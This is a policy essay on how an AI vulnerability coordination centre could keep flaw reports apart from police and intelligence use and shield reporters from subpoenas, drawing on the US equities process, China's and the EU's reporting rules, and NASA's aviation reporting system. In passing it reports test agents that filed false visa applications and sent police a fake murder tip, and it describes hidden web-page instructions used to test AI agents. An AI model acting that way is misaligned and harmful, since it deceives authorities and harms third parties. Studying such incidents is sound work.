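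A separation rule allows much of this cooperation. To catch the gang that attacked the hospital, the police need the addresses of its servers and a copy of its malicious software. They don't need an unpatched flaw in a product the gang never touched, or the name of the person who reported it. A centre can share information about attackers quite freely if the victim agrees, and withhold the rest.

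### The American equities process

An equities process is a government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Willcockson (2021), in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, traces the American one to a presidential directive under George W. Bush. Most of the public first heard of it in April 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software used by many websites. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for two years, which the administration denied. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then published some of the questions officials considered, including how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether there was another way to get it, and whether the government could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. Daniel described a bias towards disclosure but "no hard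 and fast rules".

The written policy at the time dated from 2010, and the U.S. government (2015) released it with heavy redactions. It exempted open, unclassified research paid for by the federal government, including research at federally funded centres such as the SEI, so flaws found in such research did not have to go through the process. If the Tor project was unclassified, as a proposed talk at Black Hat implies, the policy did not require a committee to decide whether Tor's users should be warned. The exemption was presumably meant to let academics publish freely, and it worked well for those who did, but it offered no protection against researchers who kept a flaw to themselves.

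Outsiders' reports were less clearly exempt. Threatpost quotes a passage on how agencies should classify flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government "prior to entry into this process". So in 2010 officials expected at least some flaws reported by companies to reach the people who decide whether to keep them secret.

A public charter replaced the policy in November 2017. Its decision-making board includes the NSA, the CIA and the FBI as well as civilian departments such as Treasury and Commerce, and the NSA acts as its secretariat. CISA takes part in this equities process, but its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* cites section 5.4 of the charter to exempt the flaws CISA collects under its disclosure policy, which "are not subject to adjudication" by the other participants. This separation rule is in force at an American government agency, which is evidence that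 such a rule is practical.

The rule has gaps, however. It covers adjudication, so the board can't vote to keep the flaw secret, but CISA's wording doesn't forbid an NSA employee from reading the report. CISA also lists potential impact on national security among the factors that can change a disclosure date. That may be harmless, since the military might need time to patch its own machines, but an agency could use the same factor to argue for delay. CERT/CC's policy has no equivalent rule and allows sponsors, including the Defense Department, its institute's main sponsor, to see reports early.

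Other exceptions favour secrecy. In 2017, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that non-disclosure agreements with outside contractors could restrict what the government did with a flaw (Kass, *Feds Unmask Cyber Bug Disclosure Policy in Move Toward Transparency*). An agency that buys a flaw on such terms may be unable to disclose it. The charter is also only executive policy, so a later administration can rewrite it. Willcockson wants Congress to put the process into law, with disclosure to the vendor as the default.

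### China's two-day rule

The Chinese law that led Microsoft to restrict its early warnings is the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 7 requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Individual finders have no such duty, but Article 10 encourages them to report to the state and lists four official databases. One belongs to the police ministry. Another belongs to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers have identified as part of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.

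Under Article 9, finders generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give an unpublished one to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell an American software company about a flaw in its product but can't send the report to CERT/CC. An AI response centre outside China would have the same problem and should expect to hear about some Chinese findings only from the affected developer.

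Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced these reports in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the industry ministry shares its reports with the national response team, which gives them to partners including the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. This is good evidence that intelligence officers have access to the reports, but it doesn't show that any particular report was used in an attack. Microsoft wrote in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, probably because of the rule. An increase after the rule took effect fits that explanation, but better hackers or better detection could also have caused it.

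The ministry has also punished a company that followed normal coordinated disclosure practice by reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a logging program that Apache maintained and that was built into a huge number of products. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

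### The European Union's 24-hour duty

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws in their products to the state. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

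Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also feared that researchers would be less willing to report flaws to a vendor that had to pass them on to the state at once. They asked lawmakers to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to start the reporting period only after a fix was available.

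Lawmakers did neither, but they limited the duty in other ways. It covers only flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has already used, so a researcher's private discovery doesn't trigger it. The team that receives a notification normally passes it to teams in the other countries where the product is sold. Article 16 allows the team to delay this on cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary, for instance while coordinated disclosure is under way. In very sensitive cases, ENISA may at first get only general information.

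The restriction to flaws already in use is the most important difference from the Chinese rule. If a European intelligence agency saw a notification, somebody else would already be exploiting the flaw and the vendor would be working on a fix. The experts' objection still has some force, because a flaw known to one gang is useful to an agency that doesn't have it yet, even if only for a few weeks. The Act's reporting articles limit who gets the information and when, but they don't forbid recipients from exploiting it. CISA's arrangement is nearly the opposite. The equities board can't keep a flaw from the vendor, but there is no stated limit on who may read the report. An AI response centre needs to limit both who can read reports and what they can do with them.

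### The clearinghouse of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, security companies and operators of critical systems share flaws that AI tools have found. It is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, check the findings, and get the worst flaws fixed first. Officials wouldn't name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN).

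Accounts differ on how deeply the NSA is involved in Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* lists it among the agencies that President Trump directed to set the group up, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts its director among the members. The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is more precise. It gives the job to the Treasury Secretary, who must consult several officials, including the defence secretary "through the Director of the National Security Agency". The NSA was therefore a required adviser rather than a founder. But it is also part of the Pentagon, which The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*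 names as one of the departments supporting Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the Pentagon as one of its three managers, with Treasury and CISA.

The order has no rule separating the clearinghouse from policing, intelligence or attack research. Its drafters must have considered misuse, because a later section lets developers show the government their unreleased models subject to confidentiality protection and limits on use. The paragraph on the clearinghouse has no similar protections. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which could include a researcher who went too far while testing. A closing clause denies anyone a legal right to enforce any part of the order.

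It is also unclear how the equities process applies to Gold Eagle. CISA's exception covers flaws that CISA collects under its own policy. But Gold Eagle is meant to discover flaws as well as receive them, and the equities process was created to weigh flaws that the government discovers. Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA's parent department all have seats on the equities board. There is no evidence that Gold Eagle has ever held back a flaw, but a company would be wise to get a written answer on how the process applies before letting it scan unpublished code.

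CERT/CC is involved again. An SEI spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute's VINCE platform would take in the reports, sort them with AI, and pass them to CERT/CC for possible disclosure (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). CISA has since moved its cases to another platform, so a reporter should ask which organisation now stores their submissions.

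Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on handling flaws, told the same outlet that researchers and vendors had built trust with CERT/CC over decades, whereas Treasury had no such relationships and no experience of coordination. Her opinion suggests the Tor affair did less lasting damage to CERT/CC than its critics predicted in 2015. Treasury also enforces US sanctions, a disadvantage she didn't mention. A researcher in Iran who finds a flaw in a water utility's software might well hesitate to send it there.

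Some critics want the government out of this work altogether. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) warns that a state clearinghouse encourages groupthink about national security and lets officials see more of companies' private technology. It favours decentralised disclosure led by industry, and cites the success of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave outside organisations direct access to a powerful model for finding flaws. But finding flaws is easier than fixing them, and according to Luta Security, developers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6%, when Gold Eagle launched. Keeping the state out removes one conflict of interest, but somebody still has to coordinate the repairs.

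### Reporting incidents to the people who punish them

On 4 October 2026, Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is among its other leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Four days earlier, an FTC official had confirmed to a news agency that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

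Later that month the task force demanded that AI companies report incidents. Anthropic had told the government that its test agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The department processed none of the applications, and the agents did not compromise its systems. According to RMF24's Polish report, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force responded that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was "not optional". It also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state police.

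The demand has no visible legal force so far. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or penalise companies that ignored it. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to give the president its recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton is considering mandatory reporting and has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat".

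He has a reasonable case. If an AI company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know, whether or not the company wants to tell it. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the breach of its health portal shows that voluntary notice can be slow. Police can also compel a company to preserve evidence, which a coordination centre can't do.

But a company that reports to this task force is giving evidence to the head of an agency that is investigating it. It will have its lawyers write the report and will admit as little as it can. The demand also applies only to incidents a company knows about, so the easiest way to comply is to look less carefully for them. These are good reasons to have two channels. Companies can be required to send a short notice to the government and the victim, and can separately give a coordination centre the full technical details in confidence.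 If the FTC wants those details, it can demand them from the company and doesn't need the centre's copy. The aviation reporting system that inspired the SAFE draft has a similar division, since NASA receives the reports but has no power to punish pilots.

### The testing centre's reporting line

The government's AI testing centre has a different problem. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models that developers submit voluntarily. On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions.

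CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published earlier, on 12 October, supports the story. Citing The Information, it described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help run the centre. The two reports agree that control was shifting towards the White House, but neither names a source, and they differ on whether the staff would move or just report informally.

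Supporters told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs both, since its budget is $10 million a year and it had little say in recent decisions about which models companies could release. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, saw a broader move towards treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter that officials decide in secret.

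The new reporting line can't have caused all of the centre's troubles, because the worst came while the centre still formally answered to the Commerce Department. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Placing an AI response centre under a suitable department is therefore not enough. Its director must also be hard to dismiss, and it must be able to publish without permission.

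### A separation rule for an AI response centre

Report handlers should do no investigative, intelligence or attack work, and should not be on loan from an agency that does. The centre can hire former police officers or spies, as the British institute did, if it says so publicly. Staff who leave for such work should wait until the centre has published or closed every case they have seen. With a final publication date of day 105, the wait is usually less than four months. The centre also needs its own name, website and email addresses. In 2014, outsiders could hardly tell CERT/CC from the other teams that worked under the CERT name.

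The centre should keep case files on computers that the host institution's other staff can't search. It should use the files only to confirm a flaw, get it fixed and warn the public, and should pass nothing to police, regulators or intelligence agencies without the reporter's consent. Legal demands need separate rules, and the only other exception should be for an immediate danger to life. For example, if a report shows that an attacker is about to shut down a hospital's equipment, the director can give the emergency services what they need to prevent it. The director should tell the reporter the same day and record the reason.

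The centre can still help the police under published terms of the kind Morgus and his colleagues recommended. It can pass on the attackers' server addresses and malicious software if the victim consents, and explain how the attack worked once the flaw is public. Information can flow more freely from the police to the centre, because a police force that learns of an unfixed flaw should be able to report it like anyone else.

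No government should be able to use its equities process to delay or withhold disclosure of a flaw reported to the centre. CISA's rule is a good starting point, but the centre's version should also forbid any recipient from using a report for surveillance or attack. An intelligence agency that runs an affected model can have only the early warning that other operators get. The rule should be in a statute if possible, and otherwise in the contracts with the host and every sponsor. A promise on the centre's website isn't enough at an institute like the SEI, where an agreement with the Defense Department sets the mission.

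A board should appoint the director for a fixed term. It should be able to dismiss the director only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job, and it should publish its reasons. The board should not include serving officials from police forces, intelligence agencies or AI regulators, or employees of AI developers. A body that both receives reports and punishes companies, as the Super Intelligence Force may end up doing, should not run the centre or appoint its staff.

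The host's researchers are the hardest to keep separate, because they work for the same employer as the centre's staff and eat in the same canteen. If they find a flaw in somebody else's model, they should report it to the centre on the day they confirm it, and the usual disclosure period should start then. They should have no access to other people's reports. The contract should also forbid the host from selling flaws or giving them to an agency before the centre has published them.

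Research that affects live users needs approval in advance. The Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 guidance on the ethics of computer research, asks researchers to consider people whom their work affects only indirectly. For example, researchers might hide instructions on a public web page to see how many AI agents follow them. The researchers deal only with software, but each agent may be acting for a real person and carrying that person's email or bank details. They could usually learn the same thing by sending their own agents, loaded with fake data, to a page that nobody else visits.

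The host should therefore treat people as research subjects if an experiment could affect their data, conversations or agents. A review panel with a majority from outside the institution should approve such experiments before they begin. Researchers must first show that they can't use a simulation or their own accounts instead. If the panel approves the experiment, it should limit the number of people affected, set an end date, and require the researchers to delete identifying data within days. The researchers should tell the developer before the experiment starts unless the panel accepts a written reason for waiting. The host should publish the panel's decision with the results, or within a year if there are none. The SEI could have answered many of its critics in 2015 with such a document.

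Outsiders can't see whether colleagues on different teams are sharing information informally, so an outside auditor should inspect the access logs and interview staff who have moved between teams at least once a year. The auditor could also report a few invented flaws in test software, disclosing them only to the centre, and watch for anyone trying to use them. Even one attempt would show that information had leaked. The absence of attempts wouldn't prove that the teams were properly separated, because a careful spy would recognise some of the decoys.

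## Protecting reporters when courts or agencies demand data

A separation rule stops a coordination centre from volunteering its files to the police, but a court can still order the centre to hand them over. The SEI faced such a demand when its Tor data was subpoenaed, and a judge can fine or jail people who defy a valid subpoena. A centre therefore can't guarantee that it will never reveal a reporter's name, and a reporter who believes such a promise may tell the centre more than is wise.

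The centre can, however, decide how much information it keeps. It has to do most of this before a demand arrives, because destroying records afterwards may be a crime.

### Keeping less to hand over

CERT/CC leaves it to reporters to keep themselves anonymous. An AI response centre could instead offer a web form that asks for no name or email address and gives the reporter a random case number and password for reading the analysts' questions later. The server must not record the IP addresses of people who use the form. An IP address led the authorities to Brian Farrell, and after the ruling in his case, an American reporter shouldn't rely on the Constitution to keep their IP address out of court.

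With an anonymous form, analysts can't ask any more questions if the reporter loses the password. The form will also appeal to people who send in machine-written junk, because it doesn't ask who they are. The centre should let reporters choose whether to give their names, and should treat an anonymous report like any other if its steps reproduce the problem.

If a reporter leaves a name, the centre should store it apart from the report, linked only by a case number. Analysts would work from the report, and two designated officials would hold the key to the contact details. If an agency then demands everything about a particular flaw, the centre can offer the technical file and argue separately about the name. This mainly prevents names from being disclosed accidentally with material that the agency had good reason to want. It doesn't defeat a subpoena that asks for the name, because a court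 can order the officials to use their key.

Deleting data gives stronger protection. Suppose a centre receives two reports a day through a web form that logs each sender's IP address. After 150 days, about as long as the Tor attack lasted, a subpoena arrives for every address in the logs.

| The centre's practice | Addresses it must hand over |
|---|---|
| Keeps logs for five months | 300 |
| Keeps logs for 30 days | 60 |
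| Keeps logs for 30 days, and half the reporters use a form that logs nothing | 30 |

The 30-day rule protects reporters only if an agency demands the data late. An agency that served a new subpoena every 30 days would collect all 300 addresses from the ordinary form. But investigators often start looking into an event months after it happened, and by then the centre would have no data on 240 of the 300 people.

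The centre needs a written deletion schedule that it follows whether or not anyone is asking for data. It can delete server logs after 30 days. It has to keep contact details while the case is open, which could be 105 days, and should delete them within a week of the case closing unless the reporter wants them kept. The same schedule must apply to backups, because a court can order the centre to retrieve a name from a backup tape. The centre can keep the access logs that its auditor inspects for longer, since they record which staff opened a file and need to identify it only by case number.

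### Answering the demand

When a demand does arrive, the centre should follow a procedure that it has already published.

1. **Send it to one lawyer.** Analysts answer no questions from investigators themselves. If an agency asks informally, the lawyer refuses and explains how to make a formal demand. A foreign police force has to go through a court in the centre's own country.

2. **Stop deleting what it covers.** The lawyer checks that the demand is valid and works out exactly which records it asks for. The centre preserves those and continues to delete everything else on schedule.

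3. **Tell the reporter.** The centre does this within two working days unless a law or court order forbids it, and asks the agency for at least 14 days so that the reporter can find a lawyer and object. If there is a gag order, the centre asks the court to set an end date and tells the reporter as soon as the order expires.

4. **Narrow it.** The lawyer first asks the agency what it is trying to find out. An investigator who wants to know how an attack worked may be satisfied with the technical file. The lawyer can also offer to answer for one case instead of a whole year's reports.

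5. **Contest it.** If the agency still wants the reporter's identity, the centre asks a judge to cancel or limit the demand. Under US federal rules, a judge can do so for a criminal subpoena if compliance would be "unreasonable or oppressive". The centre may well lose, so it should budget for the lawyers and not promise a result.

6. **Hand over only what the final order requires.** The centre keeps a record of what it gave and, when it legally can, sends the reporter a copy.

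The contract with the host institution must cover legal demands too. An agency may serve its subpoena on the university that owns the computers, as it probably would at a place like the SEI, and the university's lawyers may put the university's interests before the reporter's. The host should have to pass such demands to the centre's lawyer and should not hold the key to reporters' contact details.

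Every year the centre should publish how many demands it received, how many it contested, how many the agency or a court narrowed, and how many reporters it identified, even when a number is zero. For some national security demands, US law lets a recipient report numbers only in broad bands, but publishing those is still better than publishing nothing. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon said only that it obeyed lawful subpoenas, which didn't reveal whether it had contested any doubtful demands.

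### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

For 50 years, aviation has tested a reporting system built on these ideas. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

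The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend or fine them, started a reporting programme in May 1975. A pilot who reported flying at the wrong altitude would have been admitting it to the agency that could ground him. Linda Connell, who later directed the system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, had warned the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, it could not receive the reports itself. The union suggested NASA, which already had a group studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots.

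The FAA accepted the argument. It "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme, according to an FAA statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started on 15 April 1976. Connell gave much of the credit to James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, who insisted on strong immunity for reporters despite a "significant bureaucratic battle".

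The FAA, a regulator, still funds ASRS even though it can't use the system to catch people. Slides from NASA (2016) show that NASA itself funds the director's position, to protect the system's independence. Sponsors' money did more damage at CERT/CC, where paying sponsors got early access to reports.

### How NASA removes the reporter from the report

De-identification means removing from a report whatever could reveal who made it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process, which for a paper form goes roughly like this:

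1. The pilot writes an account of the incident. The top of the form is a tear-off strip with the pilot's name and address.
2. NASA stamps the form with the date and time of receipt. Two analysts read it within five working days, and if they find an urgent hazard, they send a warning without the pilot's name to somebody who can fix it.
3. Analysts put reports of the same event together and may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail.
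4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot and removes the name, address, date and time from its own records.
5. Analysts code the account by type of event, and others check their work. The final record goes into a database that anyone can search.
6. NASA destroys the original report, including any electronic copy.

AVweb's *ASRS* explains that NASA removes names of people and organisations from reports, along with dates, times and other details that could reveal who filed them. Even without a name, "an engine failure at Denver on the evening of 3 March" would identify the crew to anyone with a timetable.

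NASA still holds the pilot's name for a short time, and a subpoena that arrived then could expose it. Flying, a magazine for pilots, wrote that NASA usually sent the strip back within 72 hours and made no copies. Returning the strip instead of destroying it also leaves the pilot with proof of having reported in time. A pilot whom the FAA accuses can produce that proof, so NASA doesn't have to keep a list of names or confirm anything to the FAA.

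### What the immunity covers

The FAA promises not to use ASRS reports to discipline anyone, and NASA promises not to supply them for that purpose. But the FAA may learn about the same mistake from radar records or another pilot. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
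- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

The immunity is therefore narrow. A careless pilot can't use it repeatedly, because the finding stays on record and rules out another waiver for five years. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose does not get immunity by reporting it.

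The promise of confidentiality also excludes accidents and crimes. NASA tells people not to send it such reports, and gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of crimes. If one arrives anyway, NASA forwards it to the responsible agency with the sender's name attached. Accidents are probably excluded because official investigators need to know who was flying, and the crew could hardly hide it after a crash. Crimes are probably excluded because Congress would be likely to close the system after the first scandal in which it protected a drug smuggler.

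### Fifty years of reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it started and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total. According to NASA, ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though NASA counted 8,846 in February 2026.

Trust is only one influence on these numbers. They also depend on how many people are flying, and reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Online forms made reporting easier, and NASA also receives reports electronically from another industry programme. Pilots have a selfish reason to report too, since the strip may save them from a suspension. Even with that incentive, pilots would not report their own mistakes if they expected NASA to expose them.

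Connell told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that in a million reports over 36 years, "we've never violated the confidentiality of any person reporting". This is NASA's assessment of its own record, and it would be difficult to check independently because NASA has destroyed the documents an auditor would want to see. The claim is still believable, because a pilot whom the FAA had punished over a confidential report would have good reason to complain publicly, and so would the pilot's union.

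### What an AI centre would have to change

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary AI incident hub modelled partly on ASRS. The hub would sit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but doesn't punish companies. Reporters could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone. But the proposal suggested that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking "steps" to minimise retribution against organisations that reported voluntarily. A report could therefore reach a prosecutor, which would remove the ASRS feature that mattered most to the pilots.

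A coordination centre can't copy NASA's timetable exactly, because it may need to ask a reporter questions for weeks while a developer works on a fix. The case number and password can replace the strip. They let the centre contact the reporter without knowing the reporter's identity, and let the reporter prove later that they sent the report.

Removing identifying details from a report is harder for AI than for aviation. Developers that run models on their own servers often keep their users' conversations. If the centre forwards a jailbreak exactly as the reporter typed it, the developer can search its records for that text and find the reporter's account. The centre should reproduce the failure from its own account, reword the prompt until a new version works, and send the developer only the new conversation. It should also remove account numbers, file names and exact times. Once it has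 reproduced the failure, it can delete the original and still have evidence if the developer disputes the finding.

The centre won't always be able to hide a reporter's identity. A prompt may work only in its original wording, or the reporter may be one of five outside testers with access to an unreleased model, so that naming the model narrows the search to five people. The centre should explain this risk and let the reporter decide whether to go ahead. It should also reverse CERT/CC's default and give the developer a reporter's name only if the reporter asks it to, because a developer that never had the name can't use it in a lawsuit or be forced to reveal it.

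The centre also can't grant immunity. The FAA's waiver works because the FAA would otherwise impose the penalty itself. For AI, regulators and prosecutors would have to publish a similar policy, and developers would have to promise not to sue testers or close their accounts. The policy would do better to cover testers who tried to avoid harm, took no more data than they needed to show the flaw, and reported it within ten days. The FAA's requirement that a violation be "inadvertent" would exclude them, because they test models deliberately.

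### What the legal shields block

A legislature can protect a centre's records in ways that the centre can't. Existing legal protections differ mainly in who they prevent from obtaining records. For example, a law that stops journalists from obtaining a report may not stop a prosecutor.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA but is separate from it, protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Act shields them from certain kinds of liability, including under competition law, and exempts what they share from public-records requests. Companies also keep any legal privilege or trade secret protection they had. The summary says federal agencies may use the information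 only for cybersecurity purposes, but the statute has exceptions, including one for prosecuting computer fraud, which would alarm a researcher who had broken into a system to demonstrate a flaw.

The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days before 3 February 2026, when Congress renewed it and backdated the renewal to the original expiry date (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Backdating was little help to a company that had to decide in October 2025 whether to share something. A stopgap funding law then extended the Act into December. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The House's defence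 bill would extend the Act to 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate's version was stuck. On 30 November Congress still had no agreement on funding after 11 December, although another stopgap looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

Certificates of confidentiality, which protect people who take part in US health research, are much stronger. Congress created them in 1970 so that drug users could talk honestly to researchers, and the National Institutes of Health now issues them automatically for research it funds that collects sensitive, identifiable information. Researchers may not disclose that information in any legal proceeding without the participant's consent. In *People v. Newman* (1973), New York's highest court relied on the 1970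 law when it let the director of a methadone programme withhold photographs of his patients. Prosecutors wanted the photographs because a murder witness thought she had seen the killer at a clinic.

A flaw report isn't health research, so an AI centre probably couldn't get such a certificate, but legislators could copy its wording.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It exempts these reports from the state's public-records law. The office may still pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't stop a court from demanding a report or a regulator from using one against the company that filed it. The law may not last, because the FRONTIER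 Act, a bill in Congress, would replace state rules of this kind with federal ones, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

| Shield | Blocks public-records requests? | Blocks use against whoever reported? | Blocks subpoenas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's rule on ASRS reports | Not its purpose | Yes, by the FAA, except for accidents and crimes | No, but NASA has destroyed the originals |
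| Information sharing act of 2015 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Certificate of confidentiality | Yes, for identifying data | Yes, in legal proceedings | Yes, unless the participant consents |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No |

An AI centre needs a law that makes a reporter's identity immune from legal demands, as a certificate does for a patient's identity. The law should have no expiry date. Until a legislature passes one, the centre has to rely on holding as little data as possible. ASRS relies on this too, because the FAA's rule binds only the FAA and wouldn't stop a judge in a lawsuit between a passenger and an airline from asking for a report.

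### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous behaviour, stolen model files and certain dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Secretary within seven days. The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Moran said the government needed the information "to act quickly" when something went wrong (quoted in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

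The Secretary could share reports with police forces and intelligence agencies, but the bill's limits on use would apply to them too. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Reports would also be exempt from public-records requests. These protections for developers are considerably better than California's.

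It protects only the developer, though. A report must name any "known or suspected threat actor", which might be an outside researcher who got the model to misbehave without permission. The bill wouldn't stop prosecutors from using the report against that researcher, or against a user whose conversation the developer had quoted. Agencies could also use reports to respond to any risk to national security, which is broad enough to cover many purposes. And the bill doesn't forbid an intelligence agency from exploiting a flaw it reads about in a report.

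The bill would affect a coordination centre even though it imposes no duty on one. Suppose the centre confirms a serious flaw on day 3 and tells the developer. If the flaw counts as reportable, the developer must tell Commerce by day 10, and other agencies could then know about it for 35 days before the centre's notice on day 45. The centre couldn't prevent this, but it could withhold the reporter's name from the developer so that the developer couldn't include it in the report to Commerce.

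None of this is law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and in late August PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed it as introduced. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Moran will have to reintroduce it.

Two other bills are closer to the aviation model. One would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws (House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). The other, introduced on 18 November, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents. The board would have no enforcement powers, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

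### Whether protection hides crimes

One objection is that the records that expose reporters also protect victims. The SEI's data helped convict Farrell for his part in a large drug market, and Motherboard linked the same attack to a child pornography case. If the researchers had deleted every address within a day, some of those suspects might never have been caught. The witness in the Newman case may really have seen a murderer at the clinic.

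The police can often find the evidence elsewhere, as defenders of confidentiality sometimes argue. The protection should cover only the report, so that investigators can still use the victim's logs or the suspect's computer. Moran's bill follows this principle for developers. To be credible, a centre should admit that sometimes the report will be the only evidence, and protecting it will let someone escape.

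The Tor cases are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because the people in the SEI's records were strangers whose connections the researchers had intercepted, not reporters. A coordination centre's records are mostly about people who found a flaw and wanted it fixed. An investigator who searched them would find many security researchers who had broken a website's terms of use, but probably very few drug dealers.

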